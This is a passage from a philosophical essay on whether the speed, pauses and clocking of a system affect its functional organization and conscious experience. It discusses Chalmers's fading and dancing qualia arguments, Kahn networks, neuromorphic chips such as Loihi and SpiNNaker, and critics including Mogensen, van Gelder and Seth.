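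Allowing any one-to-one matching of moments leads to an absurd result. Mogensen imagines two simple minds that feel only a constant pain, one for 1 second and the other for 2. If we match each moment *t* of the shorter pain to moment 2*t* of the longer one, the two moments in each pair are indistinguishable, but the longer pain is surely worse.

A functionalist can reply that these two minds are not time-scaled copies of each other, because both run at the same speed and the second runs for twice as long. If their parts update every millisecond, one goes through 1,000 steps and the other through 2,000, so half of the longer pain has no corresponding steps in the shorter one. The simulations of the woman's life do match step for step. Comparing minds step by step is less arbitrary than choosing any mapping that happens to work, but it still assumes that corresponding steps are the right things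 to compare, which someone who thinks clock time matters will deny.

Mogensen also warns that speed may matter even if a computational model leaves it out, since the model may be incomplete. The same caution applies to the CSA, which leaves out absolute durations.

### Keeping up with the world

Speed matters much more if the surroundings don't slow down too. To a system running at a hundredth of ordinary speed in an ordinary room, people would seem to cross the room in a few hundredths of a second. Daniel Dennett argued in *Fast Thinking* (1987) that speed is essential to intelligence for a similar reason. A creature that reasons too slowly to escape its predators is not intelligent in any useful sense, however sophisticated its reasoning. But the same creature would do well if its predators were equally slow, so Dennett's argument is about speed relative to the environment and does not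 show that intelligence requires a particular number of steps per second.

Some definitions of *computational functionalism*, the view that running the right program is enough for a mind, include a speed requirement. *Is the mind a program?* defines a practical version, according to which a simulation of a human brain would have the same conscious experience as the brain. The simulation must run on a classical computer that fits on the Earth's surface, and it must simulate at least one second of brain activity per second of real time.

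This requirement limits how much detail the simulation can include, because a computer of limited size can't simulate every molecule of a brain in real time. It is reasonable for judging which simulations would be practical, but it should not decide which ones would be conscious. Suppose a simulation runs at nine-tenths of real speed and engineers move it to a slightly faster computer. It now meets the definition, although its program and states are unchanged. Anyone who thinks the move creates an experience that wasn't there before needs to explain why, particularly because the definition allows a simulation to run at 1,000 times real speed.

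A minimum speed is essential in one case, when a chip is connected to living neurons and has to keep pace with them. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* expresses doubt that a chip small enough to fit among the neurons could keep up if it had to simulate the detailed movements of neurotransmitters. A complete simulation with its own simulated surroundings does not have this problem.

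### Pauses and uneven pace

A computer can also run unevenly. Suppose it simulates a brain in steps of one millisecond, completes 500 steps, stops for an hour, and then completes another 500. It goes through all the states of one second of brain activity in the right order and in the right number of steps. But the durations in seconds are wrong, and so are their ratios. A process that occupies steps 1 to 400 should take twice as long as one that occupies steps 401 to 600, but the second takes more than an hour because the pause falls in the middle of it.

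The machine therefore satisfies the CSA but fails to preserve relative durations, at least by an outside clock. We saw earlier that an organization has to include relative durations where they decide which of two processes finishes first. A complete pause does not change which finishes first, because both processes stop. If a simulated neuron's level has 3 milliseconds left before it falls too low for another input to trigger a spike when the machine stops, it still has 3 milliseconds of simulated time left when the machine restarts. Behavior requires that processes going on together keep pace with one another, and they can do so however often the machine stops.

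Pausing only part of a system, unlike pausing all of it, can change the outcome. Suppose a chip stores our model neuron's level as an electrical charge that leaks away continuously, while a digital circuit delivers the inputs. If the digital circuit stops for 10 milliseconds between two inputs that should arrive 5 milliseconds apart, too much charge leaks away and the neuron does not fire. To preserve the organization, engineers have to pause everything that affects the outcome, including the body and any surroundings the system responds to.

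After a complete pause, the subject can't notice that anything happened, because noticing would require the pause to have changed the machine's state, and the machine resumes in exactly the state it would have been in anyway. A person waking from an operation can see from a clock that time has passed, but here the clock has stopped too. The stream of experience would seem continuous even if there were a gap in it. Mogensen similarly thinks ordinary consciousness could consist of separate bursts that represent the world as continuous. An experience of a round red patch does not have to be round or red, so an experience of something uninterrupted may itself have interruptions.

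Slowing a digital computer's clock lengthens the wait between one round of signals and the next, but the signals still travel through the processor at the same speed. A commenter pointed this out in response to *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of his paper for a general audience. For example, suppose the signals in a chip take half a nanosecond to settle. If the clock ticks a billion times per second, the chip is active half the time. With a clock 1,000 times slower, the signals still settle in half a nanosecond, and the chip waits for the other 999.5 nanoseconds of each cycle. A digital brain slowed this way pauses very often, whereas slowing a living neuron's ion channels would stretch the changes themselves.

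The commenter thought the waiting was morally irrelevant, like a period of unconsciousness. That is plausible if experience occurs only while states are changing. But Mogensen suggests that experience may instead persist between changes, as a liquid crystal display keeps showing each image until the next one replaces it. If so, a chip that paused for an hour during a headache might go on having the same moment of pain for the whole hour. The subject would never know, since it would remember only one such moment. We can't tell from functional organization which view is right, because both involve the same states and dependencies.

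Very long pauses raise another difficulty, because Chalmers's definition requires each state to cause the next reliably but sets no time limit. A machine that restarts automatically after an hour seems to qualify. If it restarts only when an engineer remembers to press a button, the next state also depends on the engineer and may never occur, so it is less clear that one state reliably causes the next. A theorist could add a time limit, but any particular limit would be hard to justify.

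### Computing a moment by hand

Chalmers extends the fading qualia argument to some very slow systems without mentioning their speed. He imagines replacing neurons one by one with tiny people, then having each person take on more of the work, keeping written records of every component's state, until one person does everything. He concludes that even this system of marks on paper would have experiences, though the person doing the work would not share them.

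If that person spent one second on each of a hundred billion neurons, a single step would take about 3,200 years. The systems in the middle of the series are also a problem, because the remaining living neurons need responses within milliseconds, and a person reading notes and writing down results can't work that fast. Chalmers must either suppose that the tiny people work at superhuman speed or slow the remaining neurons to match. If he slows them, this extension depends on the claim that speed doesn't matter, so he would need something like the argument from slowing everything together.

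In a forum post, Vasco reproduces a version of this case and uses it against computational functionalism. Someone calculates the workings of a conscious program with pen and paper, taking a thousand years to produce what would be one second of experience on a computer. According to the post, the experienced moment would still be no longer than a second, so the calculation and the experience would have different lengths. This argument confuses how long the experience feels with how long it lasts. A functionalist can say that it feels like a second and lasts for a thousand years. It would be much stranger to say that it lasts for one second on the clock of the person calculating, because no second of the thousand years would be a better candidate than any other.

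### Neurons fired separately

Arnold Zuboff's short story *The Story of a Brain* (1981) takes separation further. Scientists keep a man's brain alive in a bath and give him pleasant experiences by making its neurons fire in the right patterns. They then divide the brain, first into halves and eventually into single neurons, each in its own bath, and use devices to give each piece the impulses it would have received from the others. If the man's experience survives this, and it doesn't matter whether the neurons are close together or fire at the same time, it is hard to say why it should need these particular neurons. Similar neurons are always firing in other people's heads, so his experience might already be occurring everywhere.

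The principle of organizational invariance does not imply this conclusion. Once a device delivers a neuron's impulses according to a fixed program, the other neurons no longer affect that neuron. If one of them failed to fire, the rest would carry on. The scattered neurons therefore lack the dependencies that Chalmers's definition requires, so they do not share the original brain's organization even on the loosest reading, which requires only the same causal order.

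We can change the story so that it tests timing alone. Suppose the neurons still affect one another, but their keepers send each spike by post. Living neurons could not do this for long, because with our model's time constant, a neuron loses more than 99 percent of its raised level in a tenth of a second. If two letters arrived a day apart, the effect of the first would be gone before the second came. The keepers would have to stop each neuron between letters, or replace it with a device that waits. They would also need to work out how much each level should have decayed in simulated time, as a computer does when it resumes a paused simulation.

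A network of waiting devices could have the same CSA as the brain, even with months between spikes. It would then be an isomorph by Chalmers's definition, and the principle would imply that it has the man's experiences. The delays alone give the subject nothing to notice, though many people will find this conclusion incredible. Their intuition may also come from the scale of the system, which Chalmers's replies to Block and Searle address. An opponent who thinks the delays rule out those experiences should be able to say whether a delay of a day is too long, or a minute, or a second.

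### The comparison with relativity

Toby, a commenter on Vasco's post, replied that slow experience is not so strange because special relativity already allows it. A clock on a spaceship travelling at 99.995 percent of the speed of light runs 100 times slower than a clock on Earth, as measured from Earth. Every process in a passenger's brain slows by the same factor, but nobody would conclude that the passenger had lost consciousness.

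Vasco answered that the passenger ages normally in the ship's own frame, whereas computational functionalism implies that a program can be conscious even if it runs slowly in its own frame. Toby correctly replied that the Earth's frame is just as valid, but Vasco's distinction is the important one. An object's proper time is the time measured by a clock that travels with it. Observers in different frames measure different durations for the passenger's headache, but as Mogensen notes, they all agree on its proper time.

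On the spaceship, a neuron that takes 10 milliseconds to respond still takes 10 milliseconds by the passenger's watch, whereas in a time-scaled copy running at a hundredth of ordinary speed, the same response takes a second by a watch attached to the copy. The copy's functional states change slowly while its atoms and the watch keep their ordinary pace. On the spaceship, even the atoms slow down in the Earth's frame, so no measurement on board could detect the slowing. Someone who believes experience depends on absolute durations can therefore accept everything relativity says about the passenger and still deny that the copy is conscious.

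The comparison does refute the version of that belief in which experience depends on how long processes take in an observer's frame, because the passenger could then be conscious relative to one observer and unconscious relative to another. Any sensible requirement about duration must therefore refer to proper time. Relativity may also weaken the feeling that a moment of experience could not take a thousand years, since a moment on a fast enough ship could take that long as measured from Earth.

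Vasco's comparison with a cryopreserved brain does not help much either. He suggests that this is the closest case to a brain that has slowed down in its own frame, and he doubts that a cryopreserved brain is conscious. But a frozen brain is hardly going through its states at all, so it is more like a paused machine than a slow one. A functionalist can agree that nothing is happening in it and still hold that experience would continue if the brain were thawed without damage.

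## Can asynchronous and clocked machines have the same organization?

Slowing a whole system down leaves its events in the same order, but putting a clockless system on a clock groups its events into shared steps. These steps make no difference if the system's results never depend on timing. They can matter in a brain, because a neuron's response depends on how close together its inputs arrive.

### When delays cannot change the result

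Gilles Kahn's *The Semantics of a Simple Language for Parallel Programming* (1974) describes a class of systems that give the same results whatever their delays. In a Kahn network, programs run side by side and send one another items along one-way channels. A channel can take any finite time to deliver an item, but it keeps the items in order. A program that needs the next item from a channel has to wait for it, and cannot check whether the channel is empty and do something else in the meantime. Kahn proved that under these rules every channel carries the same sequence of items, however fast the programs and channels are.

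Suppose a program repeatedly takes one number from channel A and one from channel B and outputs their sum. If A carries 3 and then 5, and B carries 10 and then 20, the program outputs 13 and then 25, even if B's numbers arrive a week late. Kahn's rules exclude a program that forwards whichever number arrives first, which might output 3, 10, 5, 20 or 10, 20, 3, 5, depending on the delays.

Engineers can give electronic circuits a similar property. One component, the Muller C-element, turns its output on only when both inputs are on and off only when both are off. Otherwise it holds its last output, so it does not matter which input changes first. If each stage of a circuit also signals back when it has received its data, the circuit can work whether its wires are fast or slow. Alain Martin showed in 1990 that few useful circuits tolerate every possible delay, so designers usually assume that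 a few particular delays are roughly equal.

Other circuits detect which signal came first. An arbiter gives a shared resource, such as a memory, to whichever of two requests arrives earlier, and delaying one request by a billionth of a second can reverse the outcome. If the requests arrive almost together, the arbiter may take unpredictably long to settle.

Our model neuron resembles an arbiter. After one input its level falls, and it fires only if another input arrives before the level drops below 0.4. A neuron's behavior depends on the absence of spikes as well as on spikes. A Kahn program could not behave this way, because it would wait for the second input, however late.

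A Kahn network can still simulate neurons if they also send a message when they don't spike. Suppose that in every step, each simulated neuron sends "spike" or "no spike" to each neuron it connects to, and doesn't begin the next step until it has a message from every neuron that connects to it. It then multiplies its level by 0.951, the decay over one millisecond, and adds 0.6 for each spike it received. (The network needs an opening round of "no spike" messages, or neurons connected in a loop would wait for one another forever.) Message delays can now vary without affecting the result, because the decay depends on the number of messages and not on how long they take. The network represents durations as counts of steps, so every simulated arrival has to fall on a whole step.

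### What a clock can match and what it adds

A clocked machine can match any Kahn network exactly, because the network gives the same results on every schedule and a clock only selects one schedule. Each item still depends on the same earlier items. The clock also determines which events share a step, but nothing in the network depends on this.

An arbiter or a neuron is harder for a clocked machine to match. The machine can reproduce the causal order of one recorded run if its ticks are short enough to separate the events whose order mattered. But an organization also includes the runs that could have happened, and however short the ticks are, two inputs could arrive less than one tick apart. A clocked machine can therefore match the whole organization exactly only if there is a guaranteed minimum gap between signals whose order matters. Neurons don't seem to have such a guarantee, so a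 clocked copy of a brain needs the kind of tolerance discussed earlier.

### Machines modeled on the brain

Several machines that imitate networks of spiking neurons treat time differently. Intel's Loihi chip has no shared clock, but *Toward stochastic neural computing* (2023) explains that its neurons follow a discrete-time version of the leaky integrate-and-fire rule, which our model neuron follows in continuous time.

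*Neuromorphic Nearest-Neighbor Search Using Intel's Pohoiki Springs* (2020) describes how each of the chip's 128 cores, or small processing units, exchanges messages with its neighbors to signal that a step is complete. No core starts the next step until these messages arrive, so the real time a step takes depends on how much computation and communication it involves. Intel used this method, called barrier synchronization, to join 768 chips into a machine with room for about 100 million neurons.

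Loihi 2 also uses barrier synchronization. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) gives 120 cores per chip and up to 1,152 chips in the largest system, which can hold 1 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. A human brain has roughly a hundred times as many neurons.

The barrier does the same job as the "no spike" messages in the Kahn network of neurons. Loihi's cores don't need to report every silent neuron, because the message that ends a step implies that no more spikes are coming. Delays between cores therefore don't affect the result.

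Barrier messages add to the causal order. A chain of these messages makes every core's work in step 10 wait for every core's work in step 9, so by Lamport's definition each event in step 9 happened before each event in step 10. In a brain, most pairs of neurons can't influence each other within a millisecond, so many of the corresponding events would be concurrent. But the message that ends a step would be the same whether or not a particular neuron had fired, so it makes one core wait for another without making one neuron's state depend on another's. Chalmers's rules concern only how states depend on states, so on his definition the extra waiting does not change the organization.

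IBM's TrueNorth chip uses a real tick. Slides by Carney (2017) of Berkeley Lab describe a mixture of clocked and event-driven logic, in which an external signal arrives 1,000 times per second and triggers each core to begin processing its spikes. Modha, who led the project at IBM, claims that the chip and a software simulator called Compass were equivalent one-to-one "at the functional level of spikes". His team used Compass to develop applications before the manufactured chips arrived and to check the chips' logic.

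The chip's maker made this claim, but it is plausible because both systems are digital and follow the same rules tick by tick. Compass ran on conventional supercomputers, whose processors each handled many simulated neurons. If the equivalence holds, two machines with very different hardware have the same organization at the level of which neurons spike on which tick. Both could still differ in organization from a brain, since they could round the timing of real spikes in the same wrong way.

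SpiNNaker, developed at the University of Manchester, is built from ordinary small processors. *SpiNNaker*, by Brown, Chad and colleagues, describes a design with 240 × 240 nodes of 18 processors each, or just over a million processors, intended to simulate up to a billion neurons in real time. The processors are not globally synchronized, and the network that connects them is non-deterministic, so the same program can deliver its messages at different moments on different runs. The paper sums up the approach as "Time models itself", meaning that physical time represents time in the simulation, whereas Loihi uses a count of steps.

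SpiNNaker programs usually advance each neuron in steps of 1 millisecond, but the steps don't start at the same time across the machine. A spike that arrives near the boundary between two steps might count toward one step on one run and the next step on another. SpiNNaker can therefore have nearly the same range of possible sequences as the network it models without repeating any particular sequence. Simulations in neuroscience often need steps of 0.1 milliseconds, partly to avoid artificial coincidences, which makes them harder to run in real time.

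BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, represents neurons with analog circuits, whose voltages change continuously. The second-generation circuits run about 1,000 times faster than biology, so a decay that takes 20 milliseconds in a neuron takes about 20 microseconds on the chip. If the delays between neurons shrink by the same factor, the chip is close to a time-scaled copy of the biological network, though not an exact one, because analog parts differ slightly from one another.

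| Machine | Network it models most directly | Strictest reading it satisfies | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi and Loihi 2 | Neurons that change in steps | Order plus shared steps | Steps take varying amounts of real time |
| TrueNorth | Neurons that change in steps of 1 ms | Absolute durations, to the nearest tick | Timing within a tick is lost |
| SpiNNaker | Neurons that change in steps, in real time | Absolute durations, to within about a step | A spike can land in the wrong step |
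| BrainScaleS | Neurons that change continuously | Relative durations, approximately | Everything runs much faster |

Loihi's place in the table depends on measuring time with an outside clock. If we count steps instead, it also preserves relative durations, like a simulation that pauses. The table also shows that a machine's type of hardware does not determine its organization. Loihi is asynchronous but has shared steps, whereas SpiNNaker has no shared steps even though each of its processors runs on a clock.

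### From neurons to a single processor

A replacement series can change the timing in stages. First, engineers replace all the neurons with chips, each with its own clock that ticks every microsecond. The clocks are not aligned. Next, the engineers connect every chip to a common clock. Finally, they replace the chips with a single processor that updates every neuron's state in turn.

The single processor has to keep the old list of states until it has finished the new one. In the two-component organization from earlier, an input that arrives while P and Q are both off should lead to [on, off]. A processor that changed P's entry in the list and then used the changed list to update Q would get [on, on]. If it works from the old list and replaces it only at the end, it gets every step right, whatever order it updates the components in.

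| Change | Readings on which the organization changes | Cost of saying that experience changes too |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons to chips with local clocks | None, if errors stay within the neurons' variability | Fading or dancing qualia, as in Chalmers's original series |
| Local clocks to a common clock | Order plus shared steps, if the steps must be physical | Fading or dancing qualia, with no part replaced |
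| Common clock to a single processor | Absolute durations, and relative durations within a step | Fading or dancing qualia in a slowed system |

On the reading that requires only causal order, the organization stays the same throughout, provided the chips' errors are small enough. The reading that adds shared steps is harder to apply, because it depends on what a step is. If steps are only part of the theorist's description, we can describe the clockless network with microsecond steps too, and connecting the clock changes nothing. If a system must have physical ticks to have shared steps, the common clock changes the organization. But then a living brain doesn't have the organization of any CSA, which would be awkward for Chalmers, who introduced the CSA to describe systems like brains. It is therefore better to interpret steps as part of the description.

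Even if the organization changes, the principle does not imply that experience changes. An opponent who thinks a common clock would change experience needs a further claim, which we can test with Chalmers's arguments. Aligning a chip's ticks with the common clock moves each tick by less than a microsecond, about a thousandth of the variation in the timing of a typical cortical neuron's spikes. If we connect the chips to the common clock one at a time and experience fades, a subject halfway along will complain of a throbbing headache while feeling only a twinge. If red becomes blue, we can give a tenth of the chips a switch between their own clocks and the common one, and flip it to make the subject's experience alternate between the two colors.

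In one way this improves on Chalmers's own dancing qualia experiment. Flipping the switch changes only the source of the ticks, so it is harder to argue that the flip creates a new person, as it is with a change of speed. The argument is weaker if a common clock produces many shared errors, which could alter the subject's behavior, but with microsecond ticks the effect should be small.

### The people who double up

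Chalmers reaches a single worker in a similar way. In the case described earlier, tiny people replace the neurons and then "double up" on their tasks until one person does everything. The people could instead be of normal size and work outside the body, with radio links to it where necessary. If each round of doubling up halved the number of workers, it would take 37 rounds to get from a hundred billion workers to one.

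At each round, some updates that used to overlap happen one after another, but the dependencies remain. The record for one neuron still determines what the worker writes for the next, and a different record would have led to a different entry. Chalmers calls the remaining person a "causal facilitator", and he makes his conclusion conditional on the marks on paper preserving the system's causal organization.

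An opponent can dispute that condition. In a brain, one neuron affects another along a particular fiber, whereas in the last system every influence passes through the same worker. If we count the worker as a component, the system has a quite different organization, with one busy part connected to a hundred billion passive ones. Critics who think consciousness depends on physical links, such as supporters of integrated information theory, consider this difference decisive. Chalmers can reply that every system has many organizations, and that this one has the brain's as well as the simpler one because its records divide into the right number of parts with the right dependencies.

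The opponent's position still has a problem. Suppose experience depends on how much happens at once, and fades as the workers double up. After 18 rounds there are about 400,000 workers, and the system perhaps has only faint experience, yet it describes bright uniforms and reasons as well as ever. The opponent has to accept this, say that all experience disappears in a particular round, or say that the system's beliefs fade along with its experience, so that nobody is badly mistaken. In the last case, the system would still draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, and the opponent would have to explain why this no longer counts as believing.

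A single processor would also be slow. If it updated a billion neurons per second, it would need 100 seconds for each microsecond step and about three years for one second of brain activity, so this stage also relies on the earlier argument about slowing a whole system.

### Mogensen's objection from holism

Mogensen thinks that midway through a replacement series, it may be indeterminate whether the original experience remains, so it need neither fade nor suddenly disappear. Suppose each experience is identical to a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, as water is identical to H2O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of brain activity. For Joe, the system halfway along, there may be no fact of the matter about whether it is, and so none about whether he has the original vivid experience. He would definitely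 have no other experience, so he would never mistake a faint headache for a severe one.

Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the metal in a bronze of Aristotle with gold. At some point it is unclear whether a bronze is still there, but the statue never becomes a bronze of anyone else.

The reply needs the assumption that Mogensen calls neural holism, which is that activity in any one area of the brain is conscious only as part of the overall pattern. Without it, if surgeons replaced only the neurons that handle vision, the rest of the brain would presumably go on producing experiences of sound and pain, so Joe would lose his sight and not notice. If neural holism is true, replacing those neurons makes it less clear that the whole pattern is brain activity, and does not remove vision alone.

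Mogensen acknowledges that holism is controversial, but points out that Chalmers accepts a form of it for experience itself. One of the main reasons to reject holism would also weaken Chalmers's argument. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme argues that local activity in the visual areas can be enough for visual experience. If so, people may have experiences they cannot report, and Chalmers's premise that rational subjects notice their experiences looks less secure.

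An opponent could adapt this reply to the series of clocks and workers by identifying experience with a brain-wide pattern of activity that is asynchronous, or in which many things happen at once. It is vague how many chips must run on their own clocks for a network to count as asynchronous, and how many workers a network needs for many things to be happening at once. The middle cases might then be indeterminate, and no one in them would be determinately mistaken.

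This makes the opponent's position coherent but gives us little reason to accept it. Mogensen begins with a theory that many people find attractive, that experience is a kind of brain activity. Someone who thinks experience is essentially asynchronous needs separate evidence for that. Mogensen cites evidence from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene that associates consciousness with synchronized activity across distant groups of neurons, which if anything supports the opposite view. The reply also requires borderline cases of consciousness, which Chalmers finds counterintuitive. Mogensen answers that evolution from single cells to people was gradual, so a sharp boundary for consciousness would be surprising.

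### A change of experience or an experience of change

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) raise a different objection to the dancing qualia argument in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*. They agree that a person could hardly fail to notice red and blue alternating before their eyes, but they deny that flipping the switch would cause anyone to experience an alternation.

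In van Heuveln and colleagues' version, the switch exchanges the visual cortex of a man called Bob for a silicon copy. They call the whole system CarboBob when the original is connected and SiliBob when the copy is. CarboBob sees a red apple, and after the flip SiliBob sees a blue one. The experience has changed, but they argue that Chalmers gives no reason to think that SiliBob experiences a change.

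To notice the change, SiliBob would have to remember the apple as red. They argue that people remember how things looked by using some of the same mechanisms they see with, so SiliBob would use his silicon cortex to remember the apple, and would remember it as blue. As far as he could tell, it had always been blue. They support this with a case in which a silicon brain instantly replaces Bob's whole brain. The new brain would be exactly the same even if the old one had never existed, so it could hardly contain a record of how red looked to Bob.

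The whole-brain argument is the weaker of the two, because Chalmers limits the exchange to about a tenth of the brain so that no one can say the switch creates a new person. The memory argument is more serious, because it applies even if only the visual cortex changes. One reply is that SiliBob is badly wrong about how the apple looked a second ago, even though he was paying attention and his memory works normally. If that is possible, our own memories of a moment ago might be equally unreliable, and we could not rule out that our colors are dancing too.

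A better reply does not depend on memory. Suppose engineers switch only the circuits for the left half of the visual field, whether from neurons to silicon or from local clocks to a common clock. If the switch inverts color experience, the subject should see a red apple as blue on the left and red on the right. The subject can compare the two colors without memory because both are present at once. Yet the subject will sincerely say that the apple looks red all over.

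An opponent could answer this argument by combining the objection with Mogensen's holism, so that exchanging half the visual circuits would not change half the visual field. The combined position is consistent but more demanding than either objection alone.

In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides argues that the subject might notice the switch because the states of two noisy circuits will diverge. Aides compares the circuits to two slightly different videos generated by the same random program. Each looks fine, but a video that alternates between their frames might look wrong.

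Copying one circuit's state into the other before each flip also solves this problem, since each circuit then continues from where the other stopped. The problem hardly arises in the experiment with clocks, because there is only one set of chips and so no second copy to drift.

### If only inputs and outputs matter

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar defends perimetric functionalism, a view on which most of these stages could not matter. It holds that two brains have the same mental life if their input and output elements go through the same states and have the same dispositions. In a human brain, these elements are the neurons that receive signals directly from the senses and the ones that send signals directly to the muscles. On this view, the wiring between them matters only through its effects on the outputs.

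Pelczar imagines a computer that runs a vast workbook of spreadsheets in place of a brain, much like the enormous table of responses described earlier. At each moment, the computer looks up the current sensory input in the open sheet, sends the listed response to the body and opens the sheet listed next. Pelczar accepts the extreme consequence that this system has a human mind if its sheets contain the right entries. Chalmers's principle does not imply this. Pelczar also denies that the workbook's inefficient search disqualifies it, since no particular level of efficiency stands out as the minimum for intelligence.

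On this view it doesn't matter whether the internal parts share a clock, or whether one processor updates them all. Internal events could even occur in a different causal order. The timing of the outputs still matters, because Pelczar defines the relevant properties by the states of the input and output elements "at various times", and by how likely each output state is at the next moment given the input now. He doesn't specify how long a moment is, so it remains an open question whether organization includes durations, but only for the brain's inputs and outputs.

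Pelczar argues for this view with his own version of dancing qualia, in which a switch swaps a natural visual cortex for a workbook that responds in the same way. His version depends on the claim that the subject's beliefs stay the same after the switch is flipped. Chalmers can defend that claim in his version by saying that every neuron-level process goes on as before, so no new belief could form. Pelczar can't use this defense, because the processing inside the workbook is very different from that in the cortex.

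He relies instead on the claim that beliefs are input-output properties. He argues that these properties directly produce the behavior we explain by beliefs, and that natural selection favored brains for how they govern behavior. But he concedes that a critic could accept both points and still hold that thinking depends partly on how a brain produces its outputs. We do not need to settle this dispute for the series from neurons to one processor, because its stages change when and where the updates happen but keep the dependencies among the simulated neurons. Chalmers's more cautious principle therefore covers them.

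## Do real durations matter to minds, as critics of the principle argue?

Chalmers's principle applies to any system with the right dependencies among its parts, even if one second of its mental life takes a thousand years. Several philosophers and scientists think this misses something, because every mind we know of is a physical process with a pace of its own. We can test their arguments by asking which reading of "same organization" each one supports: causal order, order plus shared steps, relative durations or absolute durations. A uniformly slowed copy would differ in organization from the original only if absolute durations count.

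### Cognition in real time

In the 1990s, researchers known as dynamicists proposed describing the mind with the kind of mathematics that physicists use for pendulums and planets. The philosopher Tim van Gelder defended this idea in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998). His hypothesis has two parts. The nature hypothesis is that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, which are roughly sets of quantities that change together over time. The knowledge hypothesis is that we can understand cognitive agents in these terms.

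The dynamicists' argument about time, which *place of time in cognition* (2020) traces to van Gelder and Robert Port, goes roughly as follows:

1. Cognitive processes always unfold in real time, and a theory of cognition should explain how they do so.
2. A symbolic model, which describes thinking as a series of steps that transform symbols, gives only the order of the steps.
3. Symbolic models are therefore inadequate unless theorists add assumptions about timing.

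The dynamicists are criticizing models, and a model can leave out a real feature of the mind that minds could do without. Symbolic models leave out the brain's weight as well as the durations of its processes. To conclude anything about which systems have minds, dynamicists would need to add that nothing could think or feel without those durations. Miłkowski's point about reaction times is limited in the same way, since it concerns what psychologists need to explain.

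Van Gelder's best-known example, the centrifugal governor, is a stronger case for timing. This device kept steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turned a spindle with two weighted arms. As the engine sped up, the arms swung outward and gradually closed the steam valve. The arms and the engine affected each other continuously, with no separate step for measuring the speed and calculating a correction.

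A very simple model of a governor shows how its timing matters. Let *x* be the difference between the engine's actual speed and the intended one. Suppose the valve corrects this difference at a rate that depends on what *x* was τ seconds earlier:

dx/dt = −k × x(t − τ)

Here *k* measures how strongly the valve responds. If *k* times the delay τ is below about 1.57, the engine eventually settles at the intended speed, though it may overshoot a few times first. Above 1.57, each overshoot is larger than the one before. If *k* is 5 per second, the engine settles with a delay of 0.2 seconds, where the product is 1, but not with a delay of 0.4 seconds, where the product is 2.

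In both cases speed affects the arms, the arms affect the valve and the valve affects the speed, so causal order can't be all that matters. But if everything runs ten times slower, *k* falls to 0.5 per second and the delay grows to 2 seconds, so their product is still 1. The engine settles just as before, only more slowly. The governor is therefore evidence that relative durations matter, but not that absolute ones do.

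Van Gelder answered his commentators in *Disentangling dynamics, computation, and cognition* (1998), concluding that his hypothesis survived intact, though he recommended some refinements. He discussed the role of time and implementation, and whether different physical systems can realize the same dynamical model. The governor equation, for example, would apply equally well to a heating system with a slow thermostat. A mind that fits a set of equations could likewise be made of silicon, as long as the silicon fits them too.

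It is also unclear how much the hypothesis excludes. A digital computer is a physical system whose states change over time, so a loose definition of "dynamical system" will include it. The bibliography *Dynamics in Cognitive Science* quotes a critic who argues that van Gelder's proposals about computation are either vacuous or fail to distinguish his account from standard computational models. Van Gelder himself concluded only that cognitive systems might well be dynamical systems, and left the question to empirical research.

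### Seth's argument from time

The neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further by connecting time to consciousness itself. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. The magazine article *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, published by Noema, quotes him on the difference between an algorithm and a brain. We can set out his argument like this:

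1. An algorithm fixes only the sequence of its states. A microsecond or a million years could pass between two states, and it would still be the same algorithm.
2. Brains exist in continuous physical time, because living things must constantly resist decay.
3. Conscious experience also flows, instead of moving in jerks from one state to another.
4. Algorithms therefore leave out something important about both brains and experience.

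The first premise is right if the million years pass for the whole system at once, as in the complete pauses discussed earlier. The algorithm leaves out absolute durations, but it can represent relative durations as counts of steps.

The second premise is true of brains, but it doesn't show that consciousness depends on their pace. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), gives an example of how closely a neuron's activity is tied to keeping it alive. Some spikes seem to protect neurons from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so a neuron must fire before too much of them builds up. If the build-up and everything else in the brain ran 100 times slower, the neuron would have 100 times as long to fire and would still fire in time.

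Engineers could not slow a living brain evenly just by cooling it, because cooling slows some processes more than others. For example, it slows the opening and closing of ion channels much more than the movement of ions through an open channel. The ratios between durations would change, and the brain might stop working. This makes an evenly slowed living brain hard to build, but it doesn't show that such a brain would lack experience.

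Seth's third premise concerns continuity, which is also separate from speed. A river that moves at a hundredth of its usual pace still flows. If experience requires continuous change, a machine that jumps between states might lack experience, but a slow analog machine would not lack it for that reason. Chalmers's version with differential equations would satisfy this requirement. Whether experience flows continuously is also debatable, since Mogensen points out that an experience of something continuous could itself have gaps.

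Seth's examples support only the claim that relative durations matter, although his remarks about microseconds and millions of years seem to suggest that absolute durations matter too. In the 2025 article, he lists "fine-grained timing relations" among the features of brains that may go beyond Turing computation, the kind that ordinary computers perform. These are relations between events, and a time-scaled copy can preserve them.

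Commenting on Seth, Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. That seems especially true of timing, because a circuit without a metabolism can also change continuously and at a definite rate. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological approach but thinks it is probably a wrong turn to rely on predictive processing, the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. The argument from time does not depend on that theory, so this criticism would not affect it.

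### Rhythms and synchrony

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith offers a different biological view, which emphasizes patterns across the whole brain. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), he says that nervous systems combine cell-to-cell influence through synapses with diffuse electrical rhythms, such as the brain waves that scalp electrodes detect. These rhythms come largely from ion movements too weak to trigger a spike.

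Godfrey-Smith starts from evidence that brain rhythms go along with attention, sleep and anesthesia, in animals as different as humans and flies. He conjectures that rhythms and synapses together are central to felt experience. If he is right, a conscious machine would need something physically similar, which he thinks ordinary computers lack whatever software they run. He thinks engineers may be able to build a suitable machine, and he does not insist that it be made of living tissue.

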